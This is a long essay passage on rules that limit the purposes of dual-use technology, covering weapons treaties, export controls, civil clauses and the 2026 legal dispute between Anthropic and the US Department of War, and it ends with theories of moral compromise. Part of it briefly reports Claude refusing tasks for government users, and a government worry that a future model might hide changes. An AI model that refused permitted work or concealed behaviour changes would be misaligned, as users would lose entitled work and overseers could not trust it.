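Inspectors check the declaration and look for any sign that the site is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can infer a good deal about purpose from possession of these chemicals alone. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers found no peaceful use for Novichok agents. A state may keep Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, but never more than one tonne in total.

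By September 2019 the OPCW had carried out 4,007 industrial inspections and was making 241 a year, according to the United Nations. The American Chemical Society put the number of declared industrial sites at more than 5,000 in 2014. At 241 inspections a year, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, although they visit riskier sites more often. The rate later fell, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed an agreement to return to 241 inspections in 2027.

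Inspectors who check declarations can miss whatever a government leaves out. Any member may demand a short-notice challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. No member used this power in the treaty's first quarter-century, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would look foolish and invite a challenge in return. Inspectors had been working on Syria's declaration for more than a decade when the OPCW learned, in August 2025, of undeclared items at one site there. The information came from chemical weapons experts who had worked for the fallen Assad government, and some of the items may count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026).

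The biological treaty has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where five governments have vetoes. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian governments said that the laboratories did American-funded public health work. The Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. Most governments found the allegation unconvincing, but the treaty had no inspectors who could examine the laboratories.

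Negotiators spent the late 1990s on a protocol that would have created inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and company secrets. In 2022 the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. Any of them can still withdraw their agreement if the whole report fails, and they have only five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Even if adopted, the report would not create inspections, since its section on verification mostly sets out what a later group may discuss. Delegates still disagree over whether the results could be legally binding.

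Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also disagree about trade. In Article X they promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Some want easier access to biotechnology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as deeply contested. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that, without a protocol, each state decides for itself what the promise requires.

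Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the treaty much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became widespread. That is possible, but armies had other reasons to avoid these weapons, since germs are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own troops.

### Owning the dangerous plants

The first plan for controlling nuclear energy avoided judgments about purpose as far as it could. In March 1946, a group of consultants wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the US State Department. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They rejected the idea of letting each country run its own nuclear industry under a promise of peaceful use, with inspectors to check, because much of the work is the same for a power station as for a bomb. Inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers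 they were watching, and people that able would not want to spend their careers policing others.

The consultants proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. It would also do research, which would attract good scientists and keep it ahead of anyone trying to cheat. Countries could do safer work themselves, such as making isotopes for hospitals, under licence. A national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its owner said it was for, so other states could treat the discovery of one as a warning without arguing about motives. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain little advantage over the others.

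This would have solved the problem of inference, but it would have required countries to hand an important industry to a foreign body, and the Soviet Union to open its territory while only the United States had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented a version to the United Nations in June 1946, added that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, but the United States would not give them up until controls were working, and the talks soon deadlocked.

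The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left nuclear plants under national control. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five states that had tested weapons before 1967 promise to negotiate on disarmament.

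Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty count nuclear material and try to notice if a significant quantity goes missing, which for plutonium means eight kilograms. They don't have to judge what a government intends, as long as the records cover all of its material. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb in the 1980s, partly in undeclared buildings at a site that inspectors regularly visited. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to sign it. A country can also leave the treaty with three months' notice and keep its nuclear skills. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

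### India's peaceful explosion

India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had already shown how weak a promise of peaceful use could be. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor. India promised both countries it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes, but neither arranged for inspectors. Indian scientists separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 they exploded a device made with that plutonium under the Rajasthan desert.

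The Indian government called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful nuclear explosion, useful for mining and moving earth. The United States and the Soviet Union had both set off nuclear explosions for such purposes, so the claim was more plausible then than it sounds now. But a nuclear device that can move earth can also destroy a city. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept any explosion as peaceful, and it stopped its nuclear assistance after the test. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian team, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

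The Non-Proliferation Treaty was written to preempt the argument that a nuclear explosive could have a peaceful purpose. It requires countries without nuclear weapons to give up all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose, because a peaceful device would be the same object as a weapon. It allows these countries to have reactors and fuel for peaceful purposes but not for making weapons.

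Countries that sold nuclear equipment responded to India's test by agreeing on common terms. Seven of them met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published guidelines in 1978. A buyer had to accept inspections and promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive. Sellers also agreed to be cautious about exporting plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The guidelines closed the gap that India had used, but many poorer countries resented them. Article IV gave these countries a right to peaceful technology, yet a group they did not belong to was deciding how much of it they could buy. Their resentment grew in 2008 when the group, after pressure from Washington, exempted India, which allowed a country outside the treaty to trade on terms that other outsiders could not get.

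### Licences that depend on the buyer

Most other dual-use goods fall under ordinary export licensing. A company that wants to sell a machine tool abroad checks whether it is on its government's control list. If it is, the company tells officials who will use the tool and for what, and usually supplies a signed statement from the buyer. Officials may compare the order with the buyer's business, consult intelligence reports, and attach conditions such as a ban on resale. Many governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials warn, that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme.

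Under these rules, the same tool can go to a car factory but not to a missile factory. Whoever approves the sale still has to infer the purpose from the customer's identity and paperwork. The customer may be a front company that lies, or an honest company that later resells the goods. Investigators in Ukraine have found Western chips in Russian missiles and drones, and many of those chips reached Russia through traders in third countries.

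Forty-two governments coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and isn't a treaty. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, whereas members of CoCom, the arrangement's Cold War predecessor, could veto each other's sales to the Soviet bloc. Changes to the Wassenaar lists need every member's consent.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement put export controls on tools for internet surveillance and for breaking into computers, to keep them from governments that abuse human rights. Security researchers complained that the wording could also cover the programs they use to find and fix flaws, and in 2017 all the members agreed to narrow it.

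Consensus became much harder to reach after Russia, a member since the start, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia blocked proposals to control quantum computers and new equipment for making semiconductors. Several Western governments adopted matching controls on their own in 2024, and the European Union added such items to its common list in 2025. This got round the veto, but without the agreement of all 42 members, the controls lost some of their claim to neutrality. A list drawn up by allies looks to everyone else like a way of protecting the allies' lead, and it leaves out any supplier who isn't an ally.

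### Civilian research only

Universities and funding bodies can set their own rules that forbid some purposes. In 1986 the University of Bremen's academic senate rejected any participation in research with military uses or aims. Dozens of German universities have since adopted such a rule, known as a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*).

Supporters of civil clauses say that a university exists to serve peace and open inquiry, that military sponsors tend to want secrecy, and that students and staff should not have to help make weapons they consider wrong. Opponents answer that a democracy needs an army, that somebody has to do its research, and that a majority in the senate should not decide for a colleague who wants to help. Both sides appeal to researchers' freedom. The German constitution protects this freedom for each researcher, so many clauses work more as statements of principle than as bans.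 Bavaria's parliament prohibited civil clauses in 2024, and opponents of the ban challenged it in the state's constitutional court, arguing that it violated universities' freedom to govern themselves.

The clauses are also hard to apply. In 2011 a dispute broke out in Bremen over a professorship financed by OHB, a local company that builds both civilian and military satellites. A professor of space technology could do purely civilian work and still publish results that improve a spy satellite. The university kept its clause, but whether such work complied with it remained unclear. In practice, most clauses depend on a project's funder and stated purpose, which are visible but give little indication of who will eventually use the results.

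The law on civil clauses changes with the politics of each German state. North Rhine-Westphalia required the clauses in 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2019, while Bremen's parliament made them compulsory in 2015. Since the invasion of Ukraine, more politicians and scientists have called for abolishing them. In late 2026, a German physicist's obligations depend largely on which state she works in. This at least lets people with opposed views find a university that suits them, if they can move.

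The European Union applies a similar rule to its research programme, Horizon Europe, which has a far larger budget of over €90 billion for 2021 to 2027. Projects must focus exclusively on civil applications. A separate and much smaller defence fund supports military projects. Because the rule covers only a project's focus, a team may develop a sensor for ambulances even if an army would also like one.

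Many university associations defended this separation in a 2024 European Commission consultation because they feared that military aims would bring secrecy and make it harder to work with foreign researchers. Opponents of the separation argue that Europe pays twice for the same technology and that its armies get civilian inventions too late. The EU loosened the rule for some start-ups in 2025, and that July the Commission proposed opening the programme that begins in 2028 to research with both civilian and military uses. The civilian rule still governs most of the current programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

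A civilian-only rule also addresses some of a pacifist's concerns but almost none of the liberties bloc's, because police and border guards are civilians. The EU has financed surveillance research for both. Baltimore's planes would also have passed a civilian-only test, although their method came from the war in Iraq.

### When purpose rules work

Parties to such a rule have to agree on which purpose is forbidden, in enough detail to cover awkward cases. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention all reject gas warfare but permit chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid-based gas, which killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russia could call this police work. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021, in a vote that Russia opposed, that releasing such drugs as an aerosol is incompatible with law enforcement.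 No inspection could have settled the matter earlier, because everyone knew what had happened in the theatre and the dispute was about whether the rule allowed it.

Outsiders must also be able to recognise signs of the forbidden purpose early enough to act. These signs are clearer for uranium than for most technologies because reactor fuel and weapons require very different levels of enrichment, yet Iran spent years enriching to levels between the two. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a level that no country without nuclear weapons had produced before, and it said its aims were peaceful. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June anyway. Governments accepted the inspectors' measurements but drew different conclusions about what Iran would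 do next.

Finally, somebody must be able to check compliance, and the people who fear the forbidden use must trust what that person reports. How much checking is enough is partly a political choice, and Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can treat any conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. The chemical weapons treaty has a standing inspectorate, while the biological weapons treaty relies on governments to accuse each other of violations. A university senate has neither inspectors nor a right to read a company's defence contracts. Baltimore's contract limited the planes to four kinds of crime, but residents didn't learn how long the programme was actually keeping the images until outside auditors reported it. A supplier whose contracts forbid some purposes also struggles to check compliance, especially when the customer is an army that keeps its work secret.

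## Who may limit the uses: Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 the US military and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, fought over a contract of this kind. Anthropic let the military use the models for nearly everything, but forbade their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) told the company to drop both exceptions. Anthropic refused, and the government's response went well beyond switching to another supplier.

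### A contract with two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one, and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

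The two exceptions existed from the start. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the kind of weapon at issue as a system built on Claude that could by itself classify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack existed, and fire.

For the military's own models, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the models and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Like the biological weapons treaty, the contract banned certain purposes but did not provide for inspectors.

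In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, and the department asked for new wording that would permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the department that Claude couldn't yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. A better model or a good test might change that belief. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also told the public, as DW reported, that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that a better model would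 strengthen.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was mostly about who had the authority to limit the uses. The department didn't want to ask a supplier's permission, even for things it had no plans to do, while Anthropic was unwilling to rely on the plans of whoever was running the department.

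### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill defence orders. Judge Lin later noted that the two threats fit together badly, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as indispensable.

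Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

President Trump answered on social media at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then barred companies that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under his order, a firm that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails.

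On 3 March the department made its formal decisions under two statutes that each let it exclude risky suppliers of information technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote the four-page memorandum behind one of the decisions. He argued that Anthropic's risk level had risen as it insisted on its terms and then behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next morning he wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

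### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice, because challenges under one of the statutes can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington. The definitions of a supply chain risk in the two laws look alike but differ in a few words:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who creates the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do** | sabotage, maliciously add a function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
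| **Court** | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | For Anthropic | For the department |

Judge Lin heard the California case, which also covered the two social media orders. On 26 March she blocked all the measures before her while the case continued, but left the department free to change suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the company was not an adversary likely to sabotage anything, that the government had acted without giving it a chance to respond, and that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising them.

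The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

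Much depended on how the court read the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant something sinister, since the word comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority read it more plainly. It reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that training changes how a product works, and that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company acted "with noble intentions".

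Henderson thought this stretched the law far beyond its purpose. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being officially declared a threat to national security. Her worry seems justified. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. As a further safeguard, the statute requires the secretary to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But judges are reluctant to question such findings, and they did not question them in this case.

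The two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes but harder to reconcile on free speech. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, while Lin held that it would not have acted as it did without the public criticism. The January memorandum partly supports Katsas. It required the same term from every AI supplier, so Anthropic would probably have lost its contract even if it had refused quietly. But the memorandum doesn't explain why the order extended to firms that sold boots. Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the company's risk had grown, which is strong evidence for Lin's view.

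On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the judges would probably agree, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 exclusion remains in force until they do.

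### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The courts also differed over how much control the company had. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it could do neither. A model running on the department's systems is a fixed file that Anthropic can't access, and any replacement has to pass the department's tests before use.

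By the summer the government had narrowed its concern to the possibility that a future version might contain a change its testers would miss. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao took this seriously. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas also wrote in his opinion that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

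The majority's other example was a dispute over a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Someone senior at Anthropic had apparently asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. The record before Lin doesn't show whether that person doubted the operation's legality, the software's reliability or something else. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei told it that he had no objection.

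An army that builds its planning around one company's models has a real problem, because it will need the next model too, and whoever trains that model could make it refuse more of the army's requests. But the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in having said openly what it would refuse. A company that writes its limits into a contract does not seem especially likely to hide others in its software, although a cautious general might answer that its next set of principles could add more limits.

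### Refusing, leaving and punishing

Much of the public argument mixed up the right to refuse a sale, the right to stop buying, and the power to punish a refusal. Hardly anyone in court disputed the right to stop buying. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had offered to make the switch to another one easier.

The right to refuse a sale got less attention because the government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. That law can put the army's orders for steel ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear whether the law could make a company supply software on terms it offers to nobody, or train a model to do tasks the model now refuses.

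The fight was therefore mainly about punishment, and the government's measures reached much further than a cancelled contract:

| Measure | What it stopped | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | The department's own purchases | Nobody disputed the right to do this |
| § 4713 exclusion | Claude in the department's systems and in contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit upheld it |
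| § 3252 designation | Anthropic's supplies for national security systems | Judge Lin set it aside |
| President's order | Use by every federal agency | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's order | All business between Anthropic and any military contractor | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |

A fair way to sort the department's restrictions on Claude is by how much each protects the department as a buyer. If the department doesn't trust Claude, it has good reason to keep Claude out of a missile a contractor is building for it. It has no comparable reason to care what the same contractor's payroll office uses. The government's lawyers more or less admitted this. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the California court contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the department, which is the opposite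 of what Hegseth had posted.

By this test, the § 4713 exclusion is the hardest to classify. It covers only the department's own systems and work, as an ordinary buying decision might. But it also labels the supplier a national security risk, lets officials act before hearing objections, and binds other companies that would have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic told Lin that the measures against it could together cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A firm that expects such treatment can exercise its right to refuse only if it can afford the losses.

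### The case for leaving it to the government

The department's position can be put as an argument in three steps:

1. People whom voters can remove should choose among the lawful uses of military power.
2. Voters can remove a president, but they can't remove the managers of Anthropic.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use makes one of those choices itself.

It follows that suppliers should leave such choices to the government. There is also a practical reason to do so, because the armed forces buy from thousands of firms. If each attached its own moral conditions, a commander would need legal advice to know which tools she could use. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The company was offering some flexibility, but an officer would understandably dislike having to make that call.

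The third step is weaker than it looks, because when one of several suppliers refuses, the army loses that supplier's product but can still make the same choice. Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. The step is stronger when there are fewer suppliers or when the army depends on one of them.

The word "lawful" is a more serious problem. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't ban weapons that pick their own targets. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it had searched location data without a warrant. It had bought the data from brokers and read *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on phone records, as not applying to data bought this way. Its lawyers may have been right. But when the user interprets the law in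 secret, "all lawful uses" comes close to meaning whatever the user believes the law allows, and voters can't hold it accountable for decisions they don't know about.

### The case for letting suppliers refuse

A supplier can defend limits on use by arguing that someone who sells a tool knowing what the buyer will do with it shares some of the blame. Outside an emergency, a free society also doesn't normally force people to help with something they think seriously wrong. Both points hold even when the purpose is legal. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of several medicines to keep prisons from using them in executions, although capital punishment was lawful in most American states and many voters supported it. States looked for other suppliers or methods, and some hid their sellers' names, but Pfizer kept its government business.

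The defence is stronger where the law has not kept up with the technology. A legislator in 1990 had no reason to forbid the government to combine everybody's purchases, movements and messages into a file on each person, because no agency had enough staff to read it all. AI removes that limit. If the law permits such files only because nobody imagined them, their legality is weak evidence that the public has accepted them. Developers are also among the first to know that a capability exists and how often it fails.

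The strongest objection to this argument is that it protects every supplier's conscience, including bad ones. In 2022 Elon Musk refused an emergency request from Ukraine to activate his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People who admire Anthropic's refusal may not admire Musk's, or vice versa. A company that opposed an alliance, or simply hoped for business with the other side, could also claim to be acting on conscience. Because only a handful of firms make the most capable models, a few executives could together withhold a capability that most citizens want their army to have.

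Competition and openness about the terms both limit this danger. A buyer who learns of a supplier's limits before the sale can go elsewhere, but soldiers may die if the supplier adds them in the middle of a war. Anthropic's two exceptions were in its military terms throughout, and the department asked for a change, so the supplier's position is relatively easy to defend in this case.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

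Letting Congress set the limits would appeal to anyone who accepts the best arguments on both sides. A statute would bind every supplier and every later administration, whereas Anthropic's contract bound only one company's customers until one side withdrew. Congress debates in public, and its members represent people who fear surveillance as well as people who fear attack. The Constitution also gives it power over military spending and rules for the armed forces. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill with limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance similar to Anthropic's.

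Critics often complain that Congress is slow, and until it acts, the user's own reading of the law applies. Even after Congress acts, the work it voted to stop may go on. In 2002 the public learned of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. Congress cut off its funding in 2003, but a classified part of the same budget let some of the work continue. Journalists later reported that this work had moved to the National Security Agency under new names.

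The statutes in the Anthropic case also show that a legislature can settle only the questions it has thought of. Lin found that Congress had passed § 3252 out of concern about attacks through a global supply chain, and Henderson read § 4713 similarly. Neither law mentions a domestic company that won't sell for certain purposes. Judges still had to apply the laws as written, and the outcome in Washington depended partly on a verb that Congress had probably not chosen with this dispute in mind.

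### What the other suppliers accepted

Hours after the two posts of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. It agreed to let the department use them for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, some of it from OpenAI's own staff, the two sides added wording within days against intentional surveillance of Americans. In a memo to his employees that the press obtained, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

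He had a point about the wording on weapons, which mostly forbids what existing rules already forbade. OpenAI replied that its contract fixed those rules as they stood when it signed, so the department couldn't loosen them later. OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had, because its models would run on cloud servers with its own safety filters and its security-cleared staff would be involved. If making a product refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it, those filters seem to count too. The department accepted them anyway, which suggests that it objected more to a supplier claiming the final say over how its product is used than to occasional refusals.

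Other AI companies asked for fewer limits. The press reported in February that Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract apparently included a statement that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations. Such a clause expresses the supplier's hopes and might help an officer who wanted to object to an order, but she couldn't rely on the supplier to back her up.

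### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google had once refused such work altogether. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. When employees learned of it, more than 3,000 signed a letter in April 2018 to say that the company "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

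The protest worked because Google needed those employees more than it needed the contract. Skilled engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, while Maven was worth little to a company of Google's size. A staff protest is still an odd way to make military policy. Nobody outside the company had chosen the signers, and other employees wanted to help the armed forces. Maven continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, and has since become a standard tool of the American military. The protesters did avoid working on it themselves, which may have been all that some of them wanted.

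Google employees' influence faded. In 2024 the company dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. A company's managers can drop a promise about its conduct when they no longer want to keep it, and by then Google had competitors that had made no such promise.

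Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies supported Anthropic, their competitor, in its case before Judge Lin. They argued that the government's measures would make specialists afraid to discuss the dangers of their own products.

### Who spoke for the public

Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the future of the armed forces, and Amodei opposed surveillance in the name of democratic values. Neither leader had asked the public about these two uses. Someone who voted for Trump because of his immigration policy had not expressed a view on autonomous weapons by doing so.

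The executive branch was also divided. While the department was removing Claude from its systems, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

The judges decided only whether officials had followed two procurement statutes and the Constitution, not whether anyone should use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a human decision. If the full D.C. Circuit ruled for Anthropic, the department could still cancel its contract with the company the next day and buy a model sold without the two exceptions.

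In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and trade associations. The count reflects who had lawyers and strong feelings about the case, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of public opinion.

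## Compromise between people who want opposed things

In March 2026 the official who led the Department of War's talks with Anthropic thought the two sides were very close to a contract, although they still disagreed about who should limit the military's use of AI. They never signed it, but his view was reasonable, because people who want opposed things from a technology can sometimes agree on terms for it. Some kinds of agreement require more common ground than others, and some are likely to last longer.

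### Four kinds of agreement

In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies accept the same principle, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls, who coined the term, thought a society could have one even though reasonable people disagree about religion and philosophy. A Baptist may believe that God gave everyone a dignity the police must respect, while an atheist may believe that people's lives are their own. Both could conclude that the police shouldn't trace anyone without good grounds. Since each believes in the principle, neither has a reason to drop it after winning an election.

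Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, in which each side keeps to the terms only because continuing to fight would be worse for it. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each thought rulers should suppress the other's faith. In the invented version of Baltimore, the security and liberties blocs might accept a year of police-only flights, with outside audits, because neither is sure of a majority. If the security bloc then won every seat on the council, it would have no reason to keep the audits.

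In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes something in between. Judges often disagree about fundamental principles but still have to decide cases together. Sunstein argues that they do this by agreeing on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, two members of Baltimore's council could agree that the police need a warrant to follow a car for three days, because three days is a long time, without settling what privacy is or why it matters.

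*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) points out that people can also agree on an abstraction and leave its meaning open. Such agreements make it possible to write a constitution, but they may settle few later disputes. All fifteen judges in the Baltimore case accepted the ban on unreasonable searches but split eight to seven over whether it covered the planes.

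In the fourth kind, moral trade, the parties do not have to agree about the disputed issue. Each gives up something it cares less about in return for something it cares about more.

### Trading across moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. She offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. He accepts, and both now think the world is a better place, though neither has persuaded the other.

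Even people on opposite sides of one issue can trade if they share some other aim. For example, if Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it, their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they could agree to send both to Oxfam instead. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge tried to do this for donors to the two main parties. It closed before arranging any trades, probably because of doubts about whether election law allowed them. The Federal Election Commission had split three to three on the question. Vote swapping was more successful. In 2000 and 2004, websites let Americans in closely fought states exchange votes with people in safe ones, and a federal appeals court later ruled that this was legal.

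Suppose Baltimore's police can already search street cameras and licence-plate records without a warrant. The liberties bloc could offer to stop opposing the planes if the security bloc accepts a warrant rule for all three systems. The security bloc would give up some convenience in searches the police already make, but gain a new way to trace killers. The liberties bloc would have to accept the planes, but in return it would get protection from cameras that nobody was otherwise going to regulate.

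Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, which he divides into two parts. Each side has to believe that the other is keeping its promise. Audits can help with this, and Baltimore's liberties bloc would certainly want them, since the real police programme kept images for longer than the city had promised. Each side also has to believe that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without a deal. If a court was about to require warrants for street cameras anyway, the security bloc would be conceding something it was about to lose. Auditors can't check this, because it concerns what would have happened without the deal. Ord suggests keeping such deals short and making them with people of known character, which is harder for political blocs than for friends.

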